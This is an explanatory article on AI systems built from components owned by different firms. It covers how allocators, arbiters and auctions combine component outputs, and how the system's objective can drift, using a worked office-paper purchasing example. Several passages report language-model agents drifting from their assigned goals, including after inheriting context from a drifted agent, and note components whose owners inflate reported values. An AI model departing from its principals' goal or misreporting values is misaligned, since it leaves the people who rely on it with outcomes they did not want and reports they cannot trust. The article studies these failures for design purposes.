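# AI systems assembled from separately owned components, and drift in their overall objective

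## Components, owners and the overall objective

Some AI systems are built from parts owned by different organisations. For example, one firm trains a model that compares prices, another supplies a model that predicts delivery times, and a third combines them into a product that it sells or uses. Each firm keeps training and updating its own part, often without telling the others much about it. The firm that combined the parts has a purpose in mind for the whole, but perhaps nobody trained any of the parts for that purpose. It is therefore an open question what objective such a system pursues, how that objective can change as owners update their parts or as the system works through a long job, and how far control over individual parts can keep it stable.

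A *component* is a part of the system with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its own instructions. Different authors call it a module, expert, primitive or agent. A component's *owner* is the party that trains, tunes and updates it and can withdraw it. The *assembler* combines the components and is responsible for the whole system. At each step, an *allocator*, which may be a fixed rule or a learned model, determines which component's output takes effect. The *interface* is what passes between two components in an agreed form.

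### A purchasing assistant with three owners

A company might, for example, use an AI assistant assembled from separately owned components to buy office supplies. Owner A's component scores suppliers' offers on price, and Owner B's scores them on speed of delivery. Owner C's component handles payment by picking a payment method, obtaining authorisation and sending the money. The company is the assembler, and it wants the cheapest offer that meets its delivery deadline.

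The office now needs paper within five days, and three suppliers make offers. One charges 410 euros and delivers in nine days, one charges 440 euros and delivers in three, and one charges 520 euros and delivers tomorrow. Component A ranks the 410-euro offer first, and component B ranks the 520-euro offer first. The company would choose the 440-euro offer, which neither component ranks first. Whether the assistant buys it depends on the allocator and on how the scores from A and B combine.

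| Party | Sees | Can change | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A (price) | The offers its component receives, its own scores and training data | The price model, including what counts as a cost | The price component |
| Owner B (delivery speed) | The offers its component receives, its own delivery estimates and training data | The delivery model, including how steeply a later arrival lowers the score | The delivery component |
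| Owner C (payment) | Payee, amount, authorisation, and whether the payment went through | Fraud checks and the choice of payment methods | The payment component |
| The company (assembler) | The original request, all outputs side by side, which of them took effect, and what arrived when | The allocator, the interfaces and its own instructions to the components | Its use of any component |

Only the company has both the request and the goods, so only it can compare them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, treats the absence of such a check as a separate risk factor. This "task verification gap" arises when someone verifies each agent's behaviour but nobody compares the final output with the user's task. Reid and colleagues also explain that one organisation cannot inspect the design, configuration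 or running state of another's system, and that each organisation's logs stay on its own side. If B's scores jump after an update, the company can see the jump but not its cause, and B may never learn that the company overpaid for paper.

Designers of real payment systems divide the work in a similar way. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a protocol that divides shopping, user authorisation, the issuing of payment credentials, checkout and payment processing among seven roles. Payment providers have a narrow view like Owner C's. According to *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026), they handle credentials, risk, authorisation and execution, but not whether the product information or the seller's policy is correct. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds cryptographically signed mandates, which record what a person authorised.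 These mandates are strong evidence for the facts they cover but, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, they do not show that the signed cart matched what the person asked for, so a payment component can work flawlessly and still process the wrong order.

One example of an interface is the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online purchases that *Strabo* (2026) describes. The shopper's platform and the merchant each publish a list of capabilities, such as checkout, and a JSON schema (a machine-readable template of fields) defines each capability. Organisations that agree on a format can still interpret a field differently, and Reid and colleagues give the example of a field named "deadline". If the supplier's system takes it to mean the day of dispatch and the company takes it to mean the day of arrival, the paper delivery will be late even though every message was valid.

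### Actions, values and allocators

Much of the research on allocators borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The *state* is the situation at a given step: for the assistant, the request, the offers so far and the days left. An *action* is one of the available moves. It leads to a new state and yields a *reward*, a number. A *policy* assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards:

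$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $R(s,a)$ the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that policy $\pi$ takes there. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose accepting an offer brings a reward of 6 and ends the task, while asking for one more quote brings a reward of −1 and leads, under the current policy, to a final reward of 10 at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, asking has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, compared with 6 for accepting. In an assembly, another owner's component may choose the next action, so the Q-value of one component's action can depend on how another component behaves.

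A *single learned policy* is one model that its developer trains as a whole, on one objective, to choose every action. The company would have one network instead of the three components. This network would take in the request and the offers, make every decision, including payment, and be rewarded for orders that turn out as the company wished.

Allocators for assemblies fall into three families. Some add up the components' value estimates for each action and take the action with the highest total. Others run an auction in which components bid for the right to act and the winner pays. The rest use a learned router, a model that assigns each input to one component or to a weighted mixture of several.

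### What "modular" can mean

Researchers call many of these systems modular, but the word has no universally agreed definition, according to *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023). *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) uses it for networks that have modules, a routing function that selects among them and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. That description doesn't specify each module's training objective or owner. Modules with separate parameters can share an objective, and even modules with different objectives can belong to one owner.

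The components of a standard *mixture-of-experts* model are separate only in some of their parameters. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) explains that an "expert" in such a model is typically just one block inside a layer of the network. For each token $x_t$ (a word or piece of a word), a router gives expert $E_i$ a weight $r_{t,i}$, and the layer's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i r_{t,i}E_i(x_t)$. The experts share the rest of the network and are of no use outside it. Developers train them jointly with the shared parameters, as Pfeiffer and colleagues note, so the whole model has a single objective.

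Components can share an objective even when they share no trainable weights. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which one component writes search queries and another answers a yes-or-no question from the retrieved passage. Each component had its own trainable weights, but both were trained on the same reward, given for a correct final answer.

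Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) examine how separate the feedback must be in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. In their example, three cooks make burritos, customers fall ill from the meat, and the complaints should change only the work of the cook who adds the meat. They prove that giving the parts of a learning system different starting weights is not enough. The signals that update the parts must also be independent, meaning that one signal carries no information about another, given what happened and the parts' prior state. All policy-gradient methods, a widely used family that adjusts action probabilities directly, fail this test, while certain methods that learn Q-values pass it for decision sequences without cycles.

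Chang and colleagues write about functions inside one learner, not about firms. They also show that one can describe any policy over a fixed list of actions as a society of small functions, one for each action, that submit bids, with a rule that selects among them. Dividing a system into parts on paper therefore tells us little about it. How feedback reaches the parts and who controls it matter more.

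If the company had built the price and delivery components itself, their objectives would still differ, but the company could open both up and retrain them together. It cannot do this when A and B own them, and either owner may change its component or withdraw it. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) covers the nearest established research field, "MoErging", which builds one system out of expert models that contributors trained without access to one another's data or computing power. Even there the separation is often incomplete. Some methods require contributors to follow a special training procedure. Others need the contributors' training data, in which case the assembler could train one model on all of it. A published expert also differs from a live service such as C's, because the assembler can keep a copy that the contributor cannot alter.

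Systems with several active owners are still rare. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations seldom connected agents to one another by design. In one of their cases, the firm Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Few experiments have separate owners either; in most, one research group controls every component. These experiments can show how components with different objectives affect one another, but they can show little about what firms do when they can update or withdraw a component at will.

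Where the boundary between components runs also matters. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes *compound AI systems*, which join models, ordinary algorithms and external tools through explicit control logic. That logic determines which component processes an input, what context it receives and how the results combine. The purchasing assistant is a compound system whose components exchange text or filled-in forms. The company can log these exchanges, and it can replace A's component with a rival's that accepts the same form. Experts inside one network, by contrast, exchange arrays of numbers that nobody can read as a price or a date. Control may also pass between experts much faster. In the designs that Yadav and colleagues survey, some routers choose once per task, some once per query,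 and some for every token.

### Intended, trained and revealed objectives

Even a system with one model and one owner can behave in ways its designer did not want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a robot meant to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The ideal specification is that full goal. The design specification is what the designer gives the machine to optimise instead, such as a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour in use, which typically differs from both.

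The *overall objective* is what the assembler intends the whole system to achieve, and the *revealed objective* is what the system's behaviour serves, whatever anyone intended. The robot has one training objective between these two, while the purchasing assistant has several. Each component has a *component objective*, the result that its training or its payments reward. A is rewarded for low prices, B for early arrival and C for completed payments. A learned allocator has its own objective too. It is quite possible that no part of the system optimises the overall objective, "the cheapest offer that arrives in time".

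*Objective drift* is a growing gap between the revealed objective and the overall objective. Suppose that in January the assistant buys the 440-euro kind of offer almost every time, and that by June, after three updates from owner B, it buys the 520-euro kind in a third of cases. The company's wishes have not changed, and each update may have been an improvement by B's own measure, but the revealed objective has moved towards speed. If the assistant had bought the 520-euro kind in a third of cases from the beginning, the gap in June would be just as wide, but it would be a fault in the original design rather than drift.

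Researchers study drift on different time scales. During training, a component may stop doing its assigned job while the system's final score holds or rises, which Cao and colleagues call *role drift*. Within one long task, a language-model agent may depart from the goal in its instructions, which is usually called *goal drift*. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests whether an agent's behaviour departs from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. For example, an assistant would be drifting if it spent four of its five days collecting further quotes because collecting quotes was a sensible first step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several agents working together, where one agent's role objective can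 displace the goal of the whole system.

Over a series of tasks, the danger comes from the records and context that earlier work leaves behind. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent can write a false record into a shared environment and other agents then build on it. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when their context came from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

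On any of these scales it is hard to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts a system that reorders its priorities on new intelligence, which is acceptable, with one that optimises a mistaken reading of its users' intent. Current testing practice has no general criterion for telling the two apart, only early proposals that have not been standardised. The orders for paper pose the same difficulty. If a haulage strike began in April and made three-day delivery promises worthless, the company itself might have paid 520 euros in June, but nobody could tell that from the order book alone.

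## Adding up the components' value estimates

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) worked out how to add up the value estimates of reinforcement-learning components. Each component has its own reward function and runs its own learning process. It sends a central *arbiter* a Q-value for each available action, calculated only from its own rewards. The arbiter adds up the components' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the largest sum.

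The purchasing assistant could choose among its three offers of paper in this way. Suppose the components of Owners A and B score them as follows:

| Offer | Price score (A) | Delivery score (B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 euros, nine days | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 440 euros, three days | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 520 euros, tomorrow | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The arbiter buys the 440-euro offer, which is also the one the company wants. If each component had reported only its top-rated offer, the arbiter would have received the 410-euro and 520-euro offers but not the 440-euro compromise. Russell and Zimdars also prefer that components report values rather than recommend actions.

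The components can also be much smaller than a single learner. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) describe a toy world of 5 × 5 squares in which a rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner that tracks the positions of all three has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 states, while a food component and a wolf component need only 25² = 625 each.

All this assumes that the overall reward is the sum of the component rewards, which is not quite true for the company. Suppose a fourth supplier offers to deliver the paper tomorrow for 450 euros, and the offer scores 6 for price and 9 for delivery. Its total of 15 is higher than 12, so the arbiter buys it, even though the 440-euro offer is cheaper and arrives within the deadline. Russell and Zimdars call a policy globally optimal when it is optimal for the summed rewards. So even with a flawless arbiter,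 the system's revealed objective is the sum of what the owners reward.

A single developer can make the component rewards add up to the overall reward by starting with the overall reward and splitting it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes a method for learning the split from a team reward, and Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, assume an additive reward across the modules of one network. When components have separate owners, their rewards are set before the system is assembled and may not add up to anything the assembler wants.

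### Components that expect to be in control

A Q-value depends on who chooses the later actions, and two common learning rules treat this differently. Under *Q-learning*, component $i$ moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

which is its own reward plus the discounted value of its own favourite next action. Under *Sarsa*, it moves the estimate towards

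$$r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the arbiter in fact takes next, whether or not it suits the component.

A made-up order shows how much depends on this. The assistant can accept an offer now that is worth 6 to the price component and 6 to the delivery component. Or it can ask for new quotes, which will bring one cheap, slow offer and one fast, expensive offer. The cheap offer is worth 10 to the price component and 0 to the delivery component, and the fast offer is worth 0 to the price component and 10 to the delivery component. The assistant can buy only one of them, and future value is not discounted.

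With Q-learning, each component values asking for quotes at 10, because its estimate assumes the arbiter will then buy the offer that component prefers. The arbiter adds the two estimates to get 20, compares that with 12 for accepting the first offer, and asks for quotes. It then buys one of the two offers, so the system earns 10 instead of 12. With Sarsa, the components learn from what the arbiter actually buys. If it always buys the cheap offer, they report 10 and 0, and if it alternates evenly, they report 5 and 5. Either way, asking for quotes totals 10, so the arbiter accepts the first offer.

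The general reason is an inequality:

$$\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a')\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

The left side is the highest value that one shared action can achieve. The right side is the total when each component chooses its own action, so the two are equal only if some action is best for every component. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) reports that Russell and Zimdars proved with a counterexample that Q-learning fails here. The error is usually called the *illusion of control*.

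The illusion of control can also stall a system altogether. Suppose the assistant has its two new quotes and may put off the choice until tomorrow, with a discount factor of 0.9. If each component's estimate assumes that it will be in control tomorrow and get its 10 then, each values the delay at 9. Delay totals 18 and either purchase totals 10, so the arbiter waits. The numbers are the same every day, so the company never gets its paper. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) gives "attractor phenomenon" as another name for the illusion of control, which suits this case well.

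Sarsa avoids the error because the components' updates add up to exactly the update that a single learner would make on the summed reward. This only works if the components share a discount factor and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Fatemi and Tavakoli require both in their generalised version of the method. Firms that developed their components independently would probably not have chosen the same values.

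Separate ownership also makes it harder to keep the components' value estimates accurate. In Simpkins and Isbell's method, every module observes the action taken, the resulting change of state and its own reward. The assembler therefore has to send this information to each owner's component, and the owner has to let the component learn from it. If an owner trains a component alone and then freezes it, its Q-values don't account for how the arbiter chooses actions. When Owner B changes its component, the arbiter's choices change too, so the Q-values of Owner A's component are out of date until it learns again.

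*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) uses Q-learning despite the illusion of control, because Q-learning can learn from stored experience, which Sarsa cannot easily do, and because its estimates settle whatever the arbiter does. The paper relies on an arbiter trained on the overall reward to correct for the inflated values.

### Scores without a common unit

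Suppose that Owner B starts measuring delivery in half-days instead of days, and all its scores double. Its component still ranks the offers in the same order, so on its own it would make the same choices. But the three totals are now 11, 17 and 19, and the assistant buys the 520-euro offer. Adding a constant to all of B's scores would not have affected the purchase, since every total would have risen equally. A component's influence comes from the spread of its scores, and B's change of units doubled that spread. An update like this is enough to produce objective drift, even though no owner's wishes have changed.

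*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) traces the problem to the assumption in earlier work that all the components serve the same goal. Bhat and colleagues thought it more realistic to assume that the components have different and possibly conflicting goals. In that case, a point of one component's reward is not necessarily worth the same as a point of another's.

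Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect in the rabbit's world. Their food module received 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one. Their wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step survived. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate a replacement written by somebody else, and the system that added up Q-values settled at a clearly lower score. They had to simulate the separate authorship because, they remark, in all earlier applications a single team wrote the modules together and gave them comparable rewards.

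Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness with neural networks in three games. When the food rewards were much larger than the others, the summing system ignored the predator, and the rabbit it controlled soon died. This is evidence that the failure can be severe, but not that it is common, because they deliberately chose rewards that made summing do badly. Their method for finding *comparable* rewards is perhaps more telling, because it relied on testing the whole assembly and being able to edit every reward function in it. They tried combinations of scales until the summing system did about as well as a single network, and took the common unit from that result.

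A single designer can manage very unequal rewards. Fatemi and Tavakoli note that rewards in the video game Ms. Pac-Man run from 10 to 5,000. They suggest splitting such a reward by size into channels that each run from 0 to 1, then using fixed weights to restore the original proportions when the channels are added up. Even then, an error of 0.1 in a channel with weight 100 shifts the total by 10. The designer also knows the right weights only because they split the reward themselves.

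The company might instead rescale the scores it receives, so that each component's worst offer scores 0 and its best scores 1. That undoes B's doubling. The three offers now total 1, 1.25 and 1, and the 440-euro offer wins. But suppose a fourth supplier asks 950 euros for delivery in eight days, which scores −31 for price and 2 for delivery before rescaling. Nobody would buy this, yet it stretches the price scale so far that the other three offers look almost equally cheap. Their rescaled price scores become 1, 0.95 and 0.8, and their totals become 1, 1.45 and 1.8, so adding the fourth offer makes the assistant buy the 520-euro one.

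### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Economists know this kind of failure from the study of voting. Bhat and colleagues treated the components as voters and the arbiter as the voting rule, and applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Simpkins and Isbell's restatement, a good arbiter would meet five conditions:

- *Universality*: it can handle any possible set of components.
- *Unanimity*: if every component prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
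- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between two actions does not depend on whether some third action is available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one component's Q-values by a constant does not affect the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no component gets its way every time.

With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five conditions. Adding up Q-values violates scale invariance. Rescaling each component's Q-values to a range of 0 to 1 restores scale invariance but violates the independence condition, as the 950-euro offer showed.

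The theorem rules out less than "impossible" suggests, because its conditions are demanding. Multiplying the scores, for example, gives 9, 35 and 9 for the original three offers, and if B doubles its scores, all three products double and the 440-euro offer still wins. But multiplication fails the universality condition because Q-values can be negative, as they would be for a rabbit that loses 0.1 at every hungry step. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so an option that both components rate badly can look good. The winner also depends on where each component sets its zero point. If B added 20 to each of its scores, the products would be 189, 175 and 29, and the 410-euro offer would win.

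A company with three components doesn't need a universal rule, one that works for every conceivable set of components, and owners who agree on a unit don't need scale invariance. The theorem matters most when an assembler wants to plug in any component from any owner, unseen and unmodified, and to choose using only the components' reports. To get around it, Bhat and colleagues suggested treating arbitration as scheduling, with the trade-offs between subproblems written out explicitly. They also suggested, as Simpkins and Isbell recount, a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides for the good of the whole, but left open how it would work.

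### Arbiters with a reward of their own

Simpkins and Isbell proposed such a dictator, called Arbi-Q. The arbiter is itself a reinforcement learner. In each state it picks a component, and the system does what that component prefers. The arbiter learns from a separate reward that represents the overall objective. In the rabbit's world, this reward is 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The arbiter never compares the components' Q-values, so their scale cannot affect its choice. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, Arbi-Q's performance did not fall.

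They acknowledge a weakness in Arbi-Q, which always takes its action from a single component even though the best action may be one that no component ranks first. In the paper order, Arbi-Q could learn to follow A or B, but it could never accept the 440-euro offer.

Gupta and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their arbiter, GRACIAS, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each component in each state and takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

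$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

If B doubles its scores, the arbiter can learn to halve B's weight, and the totals return to 10, 12 and 10. Equal weights are the same as plain summing, and giving one component a weight of 1 and the rest 0 is the same as Arbi-Q. Some compromises can't win under any weights. If both components had scored the 440-euro offer at 4, for example, no pair of weights would have made it beat the other two offers, each of which got a 9 from one component and a 1 from the other.

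The two papers disagree about how good Arbi-Q is. Simpkins and Isbell report that it scores about as well as plain summing does when rewards are comparable. Gupta and colleagues found that it was unaffected by reward scales but slow, and that it settled on worse policies than GRACIAS in all three games. They add that Simpkins and Isbell drew their learning curves on different horizontal scales, and that even in those curves Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer. Gupta and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is convincing. Giving the food component full control is dangerous in almost any state because the rabbit can hardly ever ignore the wolf safely.

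Both methods need somebody to write the overall objective as a reward. Simpkins and Isbell call this a small burden but admit that it is not obvious how to do it. GRACIAS also has a requirement that matters when components have separate owners. Gupta and colleagues' argument that the joint learning converges assumes that the components learn much faster than the arbiter, so that the arbiter works with almost finished Q-values. In their experiments, they set both speeds themselves. They also show that the arbiter can work with components that were trained beforehand and then frozen, which is closer to buying a finished model. But if an owner's update changes the scale of a component's Q-values, the learned weights are immediately wrong, and the assistant will buy the wrong paper until the arbiter has adjusted.

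### Ranking the components

An assembler that cannot write an overall reward may still be able to rank its components. The company already has such a ranking, since it wants the paper to arrive in time and, among the offers that meet this condition, prefers the cheapest. Rietz and colleagues build such an arbiter for *lexicographic* priorities, under which a lower-ranked component must not worsen the results of a higher-ranked one. They point out that large weights on the important rewards cannot guarantee this, since a low-priority component with a big enough reward scale can still override the rest.

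Their method replaces the Q-values of every component except the lowest-ranked with a permission. An action is permitted if its Q-value lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ of the best that component $i$ could have:

$$c_i(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\varepsilon_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The arbiter then works with the sum

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a)$$

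The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is treated as minus infinity, so a permitted action keeps the Q-value of the lowest-ranked component, $Q_n$, and a forbidden action cannot be chosen. The method still uses addition, but every higher-ranked component can veto an action. The components learn in order of rank, each within the actions that those above it permit. They learn from what the arbiter actually does, which avoids the illusion of control. Rietz and colleagues report that in simulated robot control tasks, the method followed the priorities throughout learning, while the baselines traded them off against each other.

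With delivery ranked first and a tolerance of 4, the delivery component permits the 520-euro offer (score 9) and the 440-euro offer (score 5) but forbids the 410-euro offer (score 1). The price component then chooses the 440-euro offer. Doubling Owner A's scores doesn't change this result. But if Owner B doubles its scores, the gap between its top two scores grows from 4 to 8, and only the 520-euro offer is permitted. The tolerance is measured in B's units, so the scale problem remains for the top-ranked component. A tolerance of zero would remove the problem, but price would then matter only when two offers tied on delivery.

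### A common unit and truthful reports

Components can sometimes avoid comparing values by proposing actions in an existing unit they share. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained one policy to reach a desired speed and another to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The policies had different rewards, but both output an acceleration in metres per second squared, and the arbiter takes the lower one. The combined model had no crashes in their tests. The rule works because the lower acceleration is nearly always the more cautious choice, and because one team built both policies to fit it.

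Prices and delivery times have no such natural order, so somebody must set an exchange rate between them. The company could decide that late paper costs it 200 euros and that early paper is worth nothing extra. The three offers then cost 610, 440 and 520 euros. B's component would only have to report an expected arrival date, which the company can check against the actual delivery. Nobody can check whether the 520-euro offer deserved a 9. However, B would no longer decide how much speed is worth, and an owner may regard that decision as the most valuable part of its product.

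A common unit doesn't stop owners from misreporting values, either. Q-decomposition adds up whatever values the components report, and an owner that earns more when its component prevails has a reason to inflate them. If B doubles its scores to win the order, A can double its own. The totals then become 20, 24 and 20, and the assistant returns to the 440-euro offer until B doubles its scores again. Neither owner loses anything by exaggerating, though it would if its component had to pay for each decision it won.

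## Auctions in which components pay for the right to act

In an auction, the component that bids highest makes the next decision, pays for it and collects whatever reward follows. An owner that exaggerated by doubling its component's bids would win more decisions but lose money on some of them.

Suppose the company again counts late delivery as a cost of 200 euros, so that the three offers of paper cost it 610, 440 and 520 euros. The paper is worth 600 euros to the company, and the component that places the order receives the difference between that value and the cost. Choosing the 410-euro offer earns −10 euros, the 440-euro offer 160 and the 520-euro offer 80. As first trained, A's component picks the 410-euro offer and B's picks the 520-euro offer, so B wins the auction and the company gets its paper quickly but at a high price. As with Arbi-Q, the company doesn't get the 440-euro compromise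 because neither component picks it. But Owner A now has a reason to retrain its component. If it learned to pick the 440-euro offer, the right to place the order would be worth 160 euros to A and 80 to B. The company still has to write the overall reward, but the owners' income now depends on that reward.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

The idea goes back to the *bucket brigade* of Holland (1985), a learning rule for systems made of many small condition-action rules called classifiers. A classifier whose condition matches a message on a shared board bids to post a message of its own. If it wins, it splits its bid equally among the classifiers that posted the messages it matched. Later classifiers pay it in turn when they use its message. Holland compares classifiers to middlemen, since each survives only by taking in more than it pays out. Over many repetitions, these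 payments pass a reward at the end of a chain of actions back to the classifiers that made it possible.

Eric Baum's *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added rules for entry and bankruptcy. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), the market price of an agent's action comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent. A new agent can enter only if its expected utility is higher than its direct competitors', and agents that run out of money disappear. The test problems came from Blocks World, a simulated table of blocks on which the system had to work out that its goal was to copy a stack. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) reports that the machine learned to solve arbitrary problems of this kind efficiently if it received intermediate rewards and simple descriptive features.

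Baum also noticed that the right bid for an agent is the Q-value of its action, calculated from the whole system's reward. If every agent bids that amount, the highest bidder's action is always the best one for the system. But self-interested agents still lacked a reason to bid that way.

### The cloned Vickrey society

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, provided one, a year before their work on independent feedback. They use a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If component $i$ wins at step $t$, its utility is

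$$U^i_t = r(s_t,i)+\gamma\max_k b^k_{t+1}-\max_{j\neq i}b^j_t$$

The first term is the immediate reward from the winner's action. The second is the highest bid at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$, because the winner sells the new state to the next winner. The third is the price the winner pays, which is the highest bid among its rivals. Losers receive and pay nothing.

In a Vickrey auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose winning is worth 5 to a component. If the best rival bid is 4, any bid above 4 wins at a price of 4 and leaves a profit of 1, while a bid below 4 misses that profit. If the best rival bid is 6, the component must bid more than 6 to win, and winning then loses it 1. Bidding 5 gives the best result whatever the rivals bid.

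In a chain of auctions, however, the value of winning depends on what others will bid at the next step. Suppose that all the other components, at every step, bid the Q-values of their actions, assuming that the system acts optimally afterwards. If component $i$ wins, it collects $r(s_t,i)+\gamma\max_k Q^*(s_{t+1},k)$. This is the Q-value of its own action, so by the argument in the previous paragraph it should bid that amount. These bidding strategies therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no component can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and at each step the component with the best action wins.

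For tasks with a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly deleting every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. At the last step there is no next bid to guess, so the truthful bid is best whatever others do. The same then holds for each earlier step in turn, back to the first.

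### Why each component needs a duplicate

Under the utility formula, the previous winner receives the highest bid, but the current winner pays only the second-highest. If a component bid 100 and the next-best bid were 1, it would pay 1 and the component before it would receive 100. No component would pay the other 99, and the earlier component would learn that steering the system into this state is extremely valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They fix it by giving every component a duplicate that performs the same action, a design called the *cloned Vickrey society*. At the truthful equilibrium, a component and its duplicate bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the payments balance.

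Duplicates are also meant to prevent bad equilibria. In the paper's example, winning is worth 1 to the first component and 2 to the second, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays 0 and makes a profit of 1. To take its place, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the worse component keeps acting.

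In theory, this equilibrium still exists when duplicates are added. If one component bids 100 and all the others, including its duplicate, bid 0, no component can gain by changing its bid. The duplicates in the main experiments prevented this because they shared the weights of their bidding policies. If one learned to bid 100, so would the other, the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1, and training would lower both bids. Chang and colleagues also tried duplicates with separate weights and found little difference in the system's performance, but they trained both copies with the same algorithm. Two firms selling equivalent components might not bid against each other so reliably.

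### The bandit, Chain and Duality simulations

The simplest simulation is a single choice among four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the best bids are those same four numbers. Chang and colleagues randomly left out some components in each round so that every component sometimes won and could learn what its action was worth. They compared the cloned Vickrey society with a first-price auction, a Vickrey auction without duplicates, and a version in which components received the reward but paid no price. The cloned society's bids were closest to the true values, and it also made the best choices. Without duplicates, the Vickrey bids were more spread out. This did little harm because there was only one decision, so a bid that was too high could not affect any earlier component.

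The Chain simulation tests longer sequences. The system starts at the left end of a row of six states and earns 0.8 only if it reaches the right end within 20 steps. One component moves left and another moves right. Since bids in these experiments are random draws from learned distributions, even duplicates rarely bid exactly the same amount, so it matters which bid the previous winner receives. The paper tries three payment rules:

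| Payment rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | highest bid | highest bid |
| Vickrey | highest bid | second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | second-highest bid | second-highest bid |

Without duplicates, bids under the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving rule fell almost to zero. Under the bucket brigade, each winner gains by paying as little as possible. Under the credit-conserving rule, the value of a state depends on the second-best bidder, so it shrinks at every step away from the goal. With duplicates, both rules passed the reward back along the chain, and the credit-conserving rule learned fastest. The plain Vickrey rule, which is the one used in the theorem, produced bubbles even with duplicates, and the component for moving left outbid the one for moving right.

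The Duality simulation shows a failure that better learning would not fix. In state 1, one component can stay there for a reward of 0.3, while another can move to state 0 for 0.5. The system can then return to state 1 for another 0.5, so moving back and forth earns 0.5 per step. The only other action in state 0 leads to a trap, and its component bids 0. Under the credit-conserving rule without duplicates, state 0 sells for this second-highest bid of 0, so moving there is worth only the immediate 0.5. The component that stays can resell state 1 to itself at the second-highest bid of 0.5, so winning is worth about 0.8 to it. It wins every time, and the system earns only 0.3 per step even though every component bids truthfully. Adding duplicates raised the price of state 0 and the system's return.

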